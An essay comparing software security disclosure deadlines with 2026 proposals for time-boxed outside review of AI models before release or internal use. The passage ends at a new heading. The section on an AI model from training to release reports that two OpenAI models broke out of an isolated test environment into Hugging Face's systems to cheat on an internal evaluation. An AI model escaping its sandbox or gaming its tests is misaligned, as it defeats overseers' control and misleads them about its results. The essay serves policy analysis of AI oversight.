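# What fixed disclosure deadlines in software security imply for time-boxed AI model review

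## What is a disclosure deadline, and what is a time-boxed model review?

A disclosure deadline is a date, set in advance, on which the person who found a software flaw publishes it, whether or not anyone has fixed it. Security researchers have set such deadlines for many years, and competing firms have had to work under them. A time-boxed model review sets a similar limit for AI, giving outsiders a fixed number of days to test a new model before its developer releases it or puts it to some other use.

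In 2026, several people able to introduce such a review proposed time limits for it. Elon Musk, who owns the AI lab xAI, suggested a week or two, with rival labs doing the testing. The US government settled on up to 30 days. Dario Amodei, who runs the lab Anthropic, proposed 60 to 90 days, though for a rather different purpose. In software security, rivals have long shared dangerous secrets under deadlines, and how much of that experience applies to AI depends on how similar the two processes are.

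### A software flaw, from discovery to publication

ScanView is an invented program that hospitals use to open medical images. Each image file contains a caption, preceded by a number giving the caption's length. ScanView sets aside that much memory, then copies in the whole caption without checking that it fits. A researcher makes a file whose caption is far longer than its stated length. The surplus text spills into the neighbouring memory, where the program stores which instruction to run next. By choosing the right surplus text, she can make a hospital's computer run her own commands when somebody opens the image.

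She has found a *vulnerability*, a software flaw that an attacker can use. Her doctored file is an *exploit*, a working way to use that flaw.

If a researcher publishes a flaw in hospital software at once, hospitals and criminals learn of it on the same day, and the hospitals have no fix to install. If she tells only the *vendor*, the company or project that maintains the software and must fix it, the vendor may leave the flaw unfixed for a year, because repairs cost money and customers don't complain about a flaw they have never heard of. In the usual compromise, *coordinated disclosure*, she tells the vendor first and publishes later, on an agreed or announced date. If she writes to the vendor on 1 March and allows 90 days, her disclosure deadline is 30 May. Periods like 90 days came out of long bargaining between researchers and vendors, not from a technical requirement.

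The vendor's engineers now have a well-defined task. They open the doctored file, watch the program fail, trace the failure to a few lines of code, write a corrected version (a *patch*), check that it breaks nothing else, and send it out. Hospitals then need time to install the patch, which the researcher's deadline may or may not allow for.

Suppose the faulty lines come from a free software library that eleven other vendors also use. If ScanView's vendor ships its patch before the others, anyone who compares the old version with the new one can work out the flaw and attack the other eleven products. So the twelve vendors agree to ship their patches together and keep the vulnerability secret until then. This period of agreed secrecy is called an *embargo*. Each vendor needs the details to write its own patch, so staff at any of the twelve could leak them.

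While the vulnerability is kept secret, someone else may find it independently. This is called *rediscovery*, and the researcher usually cannot tell whether it has happened. A long embargo adds little risk for hospitals if rediscovery is rare, but if it is common, every week of secrecy leaves them open to an attacker they do not know about.

The deadline expires on 30 May, and the researcher publishes her explanation whether or not the vendors have acted. If they shipped their patches two weeks earlier, publication harms nobody. The *default at expiry* is what happens when a window closes and nobody has acted, and here it is publication. The deadline has force because the vendors don't want the explanation published before a patch exists, and they can avoid that only by shipping one in time.

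### An AI model, from training to release

Suppose a lab finishes training a model on the same day, 1 March. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's *weights*, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The lab's staff start using the model within days to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, but the public may wait weeks or months for access.

A model can do damage well before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that they did so to cheat on an internal evaluation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that an unreleased model was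 involved in the break-in, and that many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked this kind of internal use.

The *developer*, the invented lab that built the model, continues to train it, adds filters against misuse, and periodically saves a snapshot, or *checkpoint*. It gives a *reviewer*, the lab or body that tests the model, access to one of these checkpoints. That checkpoint may differ from the version the public eventually gets. An early one may be weaker or have fewer safeguards.

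Reviewers mainly look for a *dangerous capability*, an ability that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also lists loss of human control over AI systems and automation of AI research, which could amplify the other risks.

Cyberattack is the capability with the most public evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos to approved security partners, and R&D World (2026) reports the first month's results. Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical. Across about 50 partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws that the vendors had not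 known about, and it wrote working exploits unaided. The partners used the model for defense, but an attacker with the same model would find the same flaws.

Finding out whether a model has an ability like that takes more than asking it. Suppose the reviewer tells the invented model, in one message, to break into a practice server, and it fails. The reviewer then gives it a command line, a tool for inspecting running programs, fifty attempts and a day of computing time, and it gets in. *Elicitation* is getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, training or more computation. A failed test after poor elicitation is weak evidence that the ability is missing, and good elicitation takes time.

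After the reviewer reports, the developer decides what to do with the model. It may offer the model as a hosted service, keeping the weights on its own computers, or publish the weights, which makes the model *open-weight*. If a danger turns up later, the developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

Under a voluntary scheme, the developer is free to release the model if the reviewer has found nothing by the last day or has not finished. The developer wanted to release it all along, so it loses nothing when the time expires and may even gain from a slow reviewer. ScanView's vendor, by contrast, loses if it lets the disclosure deadline pass.

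### The windows on offer

The 2026 proposals use two kinds of fixed period. A *review window* is a period in which outsiders may test an AI model before it is released or used for a given purpose. A *waiting period* is a period in which nobody may use a new model for a given purpose, whether or not outsiders test it.

| Who proposed or set it | Length | Who tests | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
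| Elon Musk, July 2026 | "A week or two" | Rival labs | Release |
| Elon Musk, September 2026 | No number of days | Rival labs, leading Chinese ones included, with a shared test suite | Release |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | Up to 30 days | Outside testers, not rivals | Release |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days, voluntary | The federal government | Early sharing with other "trusted partners" |
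| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Model evaluators | Release, in that evaluation comes first |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 14 days, voluntary | No tester required | Use of the model to build its successors |
| Dario Amodei's proposal for a law, November 2026 | 60 to 90 days at first | No tester required | Use of the model to improve future frontier models |

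Musk gave the first version of his proposal in an interview with *The Economist* published on 23 July. Leading AI companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety, and each would give the others a week or two with a new model before release. The aim, in words quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, was that "competitors can keep each other honest." Musk doubted that officials who do not build frontier models could judge them. Government would act only if a company flagged a security problem that the developer was not working to fix. He wanted the scheme to start immediately and considered even six months a long delay. The proposal does not specify who would decide whether a developer was "working on" a problem, and a developer that wanted to release quickly would presumably claim to be doing so.

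By mid-September the plan had grown. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Musk named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies as participants, and described a "test harness", a set of safety evaluations that labs would run on one another's systems. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* that the labs would share the harness. In 李's fuller Chinese account, *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* ("Musk's new idea for AI safety"), each company would bring its own tests, although Musk also wanted labs to publish their testing tools.

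The difference matters because Musk's main technical complaint was that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Several labs with several private tests would address that complaint, but developers could still tune their models to a single public suite. In the same account, the rivals work through an API, which lets them send the model requests without holding its weights. That protects the developer's property, but it also rules out some forms of elicitation unless the developer adds a way for reviewers to train the model further. Musk responded to worries about theft by saying that any attempt to copy the model would appear in the logs.

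Musk compared the scheme to the film industry's age ratings, which the studios set up themselves when they feared government censorship. He said the scheme could begin immediately, without a United Nations meeting.

Demis Hassabis, who had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind by early August, proposed his own plan, which has a window of up to 30 days and does not rely on rivals as reviewers.

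### What the American order covers

President Trump signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, soon after the first results from Mythos. The government was already testing some models. In May it had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

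Under the order, officials first build a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency then consults others and decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licence or permit.

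Early access for those partners is the part of the scheme that most resembles a security embargo. A bank or a power company that gets the model early can search its own systems for flaws and patch them before attackers have anything comparable. The same order sets up a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The 30 days come before the partners get access. Public release comes later, and the order sets no earliest or latest date for it.

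The number was a compromise. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

Less is known about how the government runs the scheme, because the administration has decided not to publish the framework it agreed with the companies in August. Nolan pieced together parts of it from reports and people familiar with the process. In Nolan's account, companies should hand over models that are nearly ready for launch, not early checkpoints. The government keeps them in high-security environments with detailed logs, and the company's own employees may make only limited use of the model in the meantime. If that is right, the American window also restricts internal use, which is not in the text of the order. Open-weight models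 appear to fall outside the framework, which is odd because nobody can withdraw them after release.

### A floor in Europe and a speed limit at Anthropic

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives a minimum instead of a maximum. Its Appendix 3.4, which miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods of evaluation. That is four weeks, nearly the same as the American 30 days, but an American developer that offered three days would still be within "up to 30". Outside testers have often had a week or less.

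Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal "speed limit" on it. The passage reproduced in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) would bar a significantly more capable model from helping to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make the period much longer. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 60 to 90 days are not testing time, since Amodei proposes mandatory testing, by government agencies or organisations they license, as a separate measure.

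Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 and 60 days to commercial pressure. Amodei defends the 14 days by saying that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately working on the next one, and that the company may lengthen the wait.

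Around the same time, Anthropic also began two pauses that end when it judges that certain conditions are met, rather than on a fixed date as a review window does. It put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if its safety work is not good enough by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

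The 14-, 30- and 90-day periods belong to different policies, so their lengths don't show which is more cautious. A lab could comply fully with Amodei's 90 days and still sell the model to the public on the first day. Under Musk's plan, it could give a rival two weeks while its own staff used the model for AI research throughout.

The median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases was 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, according to a tracker cited by R&D World. A two-week review would take up nearly a third of that gap, and a 30-day review about three-fifths. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would often still be running when the same lab released its next model.

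### What the labs already share

Only Musk's plan makes competitors the reviewers, which would require the labs to share more with one another than they do now. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which they voluntarily exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. As of July 2026 its members did not share unreleased models with one another, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and xAI was not a member.

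Cooperation has grown since then. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. The three firms also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers police themselves. The firms hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

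On 29 September xAI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia in signing a voluntary White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic has gone further by giving outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access much like an employee's, but none of those organizations is a rival lab. Musk's proposal depends on one lab giving another a model before release, which none of these announcements involves.

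Whether that step would be worth taking depends on detection, leaks and free-riding. A reviewer with a week, or even a month, might not find a dangerous capability that the developer's own staff had missed. Information could also leak both ways, since a reviewer learns things about an unreleased model that a competitor would pay to know, and a developer who watches the tests learns how its rivals look for danger. Finally, labs may free-ride, or benefit from others' work without contributing their share. Good testing needs scarce staff and computing time, and every lab would gain from a safer industry whether or not it had helped check another lab's model.

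## How did software security arrive at its deadlines?

While a vulnerability stays secret and unpatched, the software's users carry the risk, usually without knowing it, and the vendor carries little. Publishing the flaw may sharply increase the users' risk until a patch arrives, but it also hurts the vendor's reputation, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry. Vendors and researchers argued for years over how long the secrecy could fairly last.

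### The vendor's date, or no date at all

For more than a decade, Google's own researchers told vendors about flaws and let them choose when to publish, as vendors preferred. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, says in its FAQ that the results "weren't particularly compelling". Many fixes took more than six months to come out, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws. These delays mattered because Project Zero had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws.

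Other researchers practised *full disclosure*, publishing all the details of a flaw immediately. They argued that publicity forced vendors to act and gave customers a chance to protect themselves. Vendors replied that most customers can do nothing with a technical write-up except wait for an update.

Bargaining power also mattered. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015), a hostile account, argues that Microsoft dominated the security industry around 2005 and used its position to impose a disclosure policy that suited it. Microsoft employed the largest share of security experts, either directly or through consultancies that feared losing its business. Makers of security products for Windows also needed its engineering help. Researchers who depended on Microsoft in these ways could hardly threaten it with a publication date.

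### Forty-five days, then sixty, then ninety

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that receives vulnerability reports and passes them to vendors, set an early deadline in October 2000. It told Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, that it would disclose every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It could publish earlier or later in unusual cases, such as when attackers were already using a flaw. CERT/CC said it aimed to balance the public's need to know against the vendor's need for time to respond.

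The policy drew complaints at once. One critic, Paller, told Government Technology that 45 days of silence helped attackers because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". Paller also thought CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps and would be criticized whatever it did.

Google (2010) proposed a 60-day limit for critical flaws. It accepted that vendors could not fix every bug in that time, but chose 60 days as the longest that users should remain exposed before someone told them enough to decide whether to switch off a service, restrict access to it or press the vendor for information.

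Google's Project Zero started work in 2014 with a 90-day deadline, and Google then applied the same deadline across the rest of the company (Google, 2015). By then Yahoo also allowed 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from outside researchers, allowed 120. Google called its deadline "middle-of-the-road" and reasonable for the industry at the time.

CERT/CC weighed two competing interests, and Google considered first exposure and later what other finders did. The 30-day American window for AI models was a similar compromise. None of the organisations that set software deadlines said it had based its number on measurements of how long repairs take.

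### Two days in January 2015

On Sunday 11 January 2015, Project Zero published a flaw in how Windows handles user profiles at log-on, along with sample code for exploiting it. Microsoft had a patch ready for release on Tuesday. According to Naked Security (2015), the security firm Sophos's blog, Google apparently knew that, and the two companies had already clashed once in the same way.

Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, said that Microsoft had asked Google to wait. In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Betz conceded that Google had kept to its announced timetable, but wrote that its decision not to wait felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" and that customers might suffer as a result. Betz also argued that vendors need different amounts of time for different repairs, because an online service is simpler to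 update than an old platform on which tens of thousands of people have built applications.

Betz also claimed that attackers exploit almost none of the privately reported flaws before the fix comes out, and few of them afterwards, but more often exploit flaws that are made public before a patch exists. Betz gave no figures. Even if the pattern is real, it may not show that early publication causes attacks, because some of those flaws may have become public only because attackers were already using them.

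Microsoft also objected to companies treating their rivals this way. It did not think it would be right for its own researchers to find flaws in competitors' products, press for a fix by a certain date and then publish details that an attacker could use. Musk's plan for AI labs to test one another's models could draw the same objection.

Google argued in its defence that attackers invest far more in finding flaws than defenders do, so "advanced and stealthy actors" often know about a flaw in a major product before Google finds it. Project Zero later added that publishing a handful of unpatched flaws barely changes what attackers can do, because a typical report covers only one flaw in the chain an attack requires, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find a substitute. That argument depended on the work needed to turn a report into a working attack, which AI has since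 greatly reduced.

A month after the quarrel, Google moved any deadline that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday to the next working day. It also gave vendors a 14-day *grace period* if, before the deadline expired, they named a release date within those 14 days. Microsoft's Tuesday patch would have qualified easily. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, judged the concessions reasonable and thought vendors would still be under pressure to patch quickly. A commentator named Storms argued in TechCentral.ie that the change was an admission by Google that a wholly automatic process was wrong.

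### Project Zero's rule, day by day

The disclosure period starts when Project Zero sends the vendor its technical report, which states the deadline. The deadline applies even if the vendor does not agree or reply. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which the team used from 2021 until November 2026, the vendor had 90 days to make a patch available to users. If it met that deadline, Project Zero published 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. Otherwise, Project Zero published on day 90.

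The grace period remained, but any extra days a vendor took came out of the 30 days users had to install the patch. In an example from Willis (2021), who announced the policy, a vendor released a patch on day 100 and the details were published on day 120, leaving users 20 days to install it.

Under Google's 2015 rule, Project Zero published when the patch came out, or on day 90 if there was none, which left users no time to install the patch before publication. In a trial that Willis (2020) announced, Project Zero waited the full 90 days even if the patch came early, and it returned to a similar policy in November 2026. The table shows when Project Zero would publish under four versions of the rule, assuming the vendor asks for a grace period whenever one is available.

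| Patch reaches users | 2015 rule | 90+30 (2021–2026) | "Full 90" (from November 2026) | "Full 30" (from January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 30, 17 days before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 30, 53 days before the patch |
| Day 100 | Day 100 | Day 120 | Day 90, 10 days before the patch | Day 30, 70 days before the patch |
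| Day 150 | Day 90, 60 days before the patch | Day 90, 60 days before the patch | Day 90, 60 days before the patch | Day 30, 120 days before the patch |

If attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets 7 days, with a possible 3-day grace period. Keeping such a flaw secret protects users only from attackers who have not yet heard of it, and leaves users unaware that they need to defend themselves.

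When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the report as an ordinary bug without waiting for the deadline. The vendor has in effect said that the flaw is not a security problem, and so has no grounds for asking anyone to keep it secret. Project Zero says vendors assess its reports more carefully as a result.

By mid-2025 Google had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of processor design flaws that stayed secret for 216 days. Four other extensions were for flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems, which took 136 to 174 days.

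In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor (Willis, 2025). The announcement names the vendor and product and gives the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but it includes no technical details.

The announcement is for companies further down the supply chain. ScanView, the invented hospital program from earlier, got its faulty code from a free library. The library's developers might fix the flaw within two weeks, but hospitals remain exposed until ScanView's vendor puts the corrected library into its product. With an early notice, the vendor knows to start asking questions.

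Willis did not expect this to help attackers, since everybody already assumes that complex software has flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier on Security, 2025). Willis's answer looks weaker now than it did in 2025, because an attacker who learns that a component has a new, unpatched flaw can have an AI model search that component at little cost.

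### Why vendors believed the date

Project Zero can publish without a vendor's consent because it has the technical details, and it tells the vendor in its first message what will happen on day 90. OpenAI is less strict when it reports flaws in other people's software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timeline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's permission, though it reserves the right to publish without it if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor fails to act. A vendor that gets a report from OpenAI therefore has no date to plan around and may reasonably guess that it has plenty of time.

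Google competes with many of the companies whose software Project Zero examines, so it had to apply the same 90-day deadline to its own products. If Android had been exempt, Apple or Microsoft could have dismissed the deadline as a way to hurt competitors. Project Zero also does not normally share its reports on other companies' software with the rest of Google, even when Google relies on that software and could benefit from knowing early.

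Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, gives some evidence that the equal treatment is real. On 3 November 2026 it listed six reports whose deadlines had passed without a fix, and five of them concerned Android or Google's Pixel phones. Google had received the oldest on 17 March, more than seven months earlier. The list reflects well on Project Zero but less well on the rest of Google, which evidently did not feel enough pressure from its own staff's public deadlines to meet them.

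Google also put its exceptions in writing and left little to discretion. Wisniewski, another commentator in TechCentral.ie's report, suggested that an automatic rule protected Google from accusations of being vindictive. Google engineers had faced such accusations before, after publishing Microsoft flaws on only a few days' notice.

Even a finder that is free to publish can weaken its deadline by letting it pass. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, and for most of 2026 it had a 90-day disclosure policy. In June the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings were past the deadline and Anthropic had published none of them. Another 168 would reach it within 30 days. VulnCheck also thought the policy contradicted itself about when Anthropic would publish.

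In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some reports of high- and critical-severity flaws were overdue and still unpublished. The company gave the maintainers of the affected projects another 30 days. This may have been better for anyone running the unpatched software, but it also taught maintainers that Anthropic's deadlines could be extended.

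A lab reviewing a rival's model under Musk's plan would have less power than any of these finders. It could alert the government, but the plan, as reported, gives it no right to publish its findings or to stop the release on its own.

### What changed in 2026

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days made sense while others rarely found it independently. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero no longer considered such rediscovery rare. AI has helped attackers find flaws faster and made it more likely that several parties, some of them malicious, will find the same one.

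AI has also undermined the 30-day period for installing patches. Working out a flaw from its patch once took skill and time, but Silvanovich now treats the delay between a patch and an attack as roughly zero, while admitting that this model is imperfect. If it is close to the truth, withholding the details for a month after the patch hides them more from defenders than from attackers.

The number of reports was a problem too. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it sent Apple nine reports on 30 October alone. Staff had been messaging vendors about whether a particular change counted as a fix and whether a grace period applied, and they could not keep doing this for so many reports.

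Under the new policy, "Full X", Project Zero therefore publishes X days after it sends the report, regardless of the patch. X is 90 for now, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The policy removes the grace period and the extra 30 days. Project Zero will still publish early if the vendor asks it to or if the details are already public, and flaws under active attack stay under Google's separate rule. It expects to keep granting occasional exceptions for hardware.

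The first stage gives vendors that patch before day 60 more time between the patch and the release of the details than the old policy did. A vendor that patches on day 10, for example, now has 80 days, up from 30 under 90+30. The later stages are stricter. A vendor that needs 83 days to patch will leave its users exposed to a published flaw for 23 days in 2027 and 53 days in 2028.

Anthropic announced its own change three days after Google's. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. It says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

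The two policies differ on points that Google had argued about for years. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for timing because it affects how much damage an attack does, but not whether attackers find the flaw. Anthropic sets its windows by severity, which seems sensible in principle because expected harm depends on both damage and likelihood. But someone has to rate every flaw, and vendors will dispute the ratings, whereas Project Zero wants a rule that a computer can apply.

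Anthropic also kept much of what Project Zero abolished. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will generally wait 30 days (previously 45) after a patch before publishing full technical details. If Silvanovich is right about how quickly attackers can read a patch, those 30 days do little good. The two companies presumably have similar evidence about attackers, but neither has published enough of it for outsiders to judge.

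Anthropic departs furthest from older practice by limiting how much it reports. A human researcher generally checks each finding before it is reported, and Anthropic tries to agree a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has checked. The company also publishes a ledger containing a *hash* of each finding, a short string of characters calculated from the text. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that they match the earlier entry.

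OpenAI has put more effort into organising the response to flaws than into setting deadlines. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes OpenAI's five-stage plan, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. OpenAI based the plan on its experience with PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, researchers at Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, and OpenAI then spent two months coordinating the response with maintainers, researchers and security firms.

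CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still specified 45 days in mid-2026, 25 years after CERT/CC chose that number. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, allows vendors 120 days. It also lets VulnCheck give the details to its own customers before the vendor has finished a patch, so they can defend themselves while everyone else waits.

### How short is too short?

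The PHP case supports both sides. The security company Wiz independently found the same flaw, along with a second one. If two friendly teams could find the flaw within a short time, a hostile team could have found it too. That is the main argument for shorter windows, and it gets stronger as more people have access to capable models. Those models can also help write the patch, so a vendor should need less time than in 2015.

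But the PHP response took two months, even with OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare all helping the maintainers. Few open-source projects could expect that much help. The group used part of the time to prepare protections for websites before anyone published the flaws. A strict 30-day deadline would have revealed the details to attackers about halfway through the response.

Project Zero's tracker gives a rough idea of how far vendors are from meeting a 30-day deadline. Of the 57 fixed reports it listed for 2026, vendors had fixed 19 within 30 days. Microsoft fixed one Windows flaw in 8 days and another in 19, and the volunteers behind FreeType, a library that draws text on screens, needed at most 4 days. Several Samsung and Imagination fixes took more than 80 days. These figures probably understate how quickly vendors could work, since all of them had 90 days and some waited for a scheduled monthly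 release. A vendor with a 30-day deadline might release more often.

Volunteer projects are short of people to fix vulnerabilities. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that had been patched. Many of the reports were recent, and more than 3,000 had gone to maintainers without an independent check, so some will turn out to be false alarms. Even so, a shorter deadline can only bring the publication date forward, without giving a project more maintainers.

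Some repairs also involve more than writing code. Anthropic accepts that vendors can't always fix flaws in critical infrastructure, or flaws that require changing a shared technical standard, within 30 or 45 days, and it will agree a separate timetable for those. Similarly, ScanView's vendor might produce a patch by day 25, but a hospital that needs a fortnight to test it on its own machines would still be running the old version when the details came out.

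The vendors Silvanovich consulted had two further worries about overly aggressive deadlines. One was that engineers might fix flaws with deadlines before more serious flaws without them. Project Zero had already acknowledged that some vendors prioritized its reports over reports without a deadline. The other worry was that vendors might decide they could never meet the deadlines and stop trying. Missing a deadline is embarrassing when it is rare, but it may draw little attention when a vendor and all its competitors miss most of them.

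Project Zero chose to lower the limit in stages because of these objections, and is counting on vendors to speed up their repairs in the 14 months before January 2028. If they do not, Google will publish many unpatched flaws.

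## Do fixed deadlines get flaws fixed sooner?

Google is shortening its deadline to 30 days in the hope that vendors will fix flaws faster. Economists had modelled how deadlines affect repair times by 2008, and organisations that report flaws have since kept enough records to partly test whether deadlines speed up repairs.

### Why a vendor patches late

A vendor can usually produce a patch sooner by spending more, for instance by moving engineers off other work. It bears only a small part of the harm from delay, mainly through lost customers, so a vendor that minimizes its own costs will patch later than would be best for it and its users together.

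Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built a model around this problem. A vendor decides when to release the patch, and a social planner (CERT/CC, say) decides how long the flaw stays secret. In simplified form, the vendor picks the patch day *t* that minimises

C(t) + λ × L(t, T)

Here C(t) is the cost of having a patch ready by day *t*, and L(t, T) is what users lose if the patch arrives on day *t* and the planner publishes on day *T*. The fraction λ, between 0 and 1, is the vendor's share of those losses. The planner wants to minimise C(t) + L(t, T), which counts the users' losses in full, but it can only choose *T* because it can't write the patch itself.

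Suppose, using invented numbers, that patching ScanView, the hospital program, in *t* days costs the vendor $1.44 million divided by *t*, so a 60-day patch costs $24,000 and a 120-day patch costs $12,000. Attacks cost hospitals $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, and $4,000 a day once it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a tenth of these losses.

| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Cost of the patch | Hospitals' losses | Total |
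|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | $12,000 | $120,000 | $132,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $16,000 | $90,000 | $106,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $24,000 | $60,000 | $84,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 60 | $24,000 | $150,000 | $174,000 |
| Day 0 (immediate publication) | Day 60 | $24,000 | $240,000 | $264,000 |

With no deadline, the vendor patches on day 120, when waiting another day would save it about $100 on the repair but add $100 to its share of the losses. If it bore all the losses, it would patch on about day 38. Publishing the flaw raises its share to $400 a day, which is enough to justify paying for a patch on day 60 but not earlier. A deadline between day 60 and day 120 brings the patch forward to the deadline. With a shorter deadline, the vendor still patches on day 60, and attackers have more days to read about the unpatched flaw. In this example, any deadline shorter than 44 days is worse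 than having none.

The best deadline depends on the costs involved. If AI tools cut the cost of repairs by three-quarters, the best deadline in the example falls from 60 days to 30. If attackers find the flaw on their own so often that secrecy protects nobody, the hospitals lose $4,000 a day from the start, and the vendor patches on day 60 whatever the planner does. Publishing early then does no extra harm, but it doesn't speed up the patch either. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a contest between vendors, users and a hacker, in which disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown flaws cheaply, as AI now allows.

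*Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2007) gives different advice. In its model, a vendor may release a patch even with no time limit, so the planner does not always need to threaten disclosure to get one. ScanView's vendor likewise patches on day 120 without a deadline, though a planner that cares about speed would still want one. The advice differs more when several vendors share a flaw. No policy can then guarantee that every vendor will patch, and if all of them do, the best period lies between the periods that would suit each vendor alone. The model also implies that warning selected users before a patch exists does not always leave society better off. The American order's early access for "trusted partners" is roughly that kind of warning.

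None of these models gives a number of days for the deadline. To calculate one, a planner would need to know the vendor's costs, the users' losses and how often attackers find the same flaw, and finders usually know none of these.

### Publication and the threat of publication

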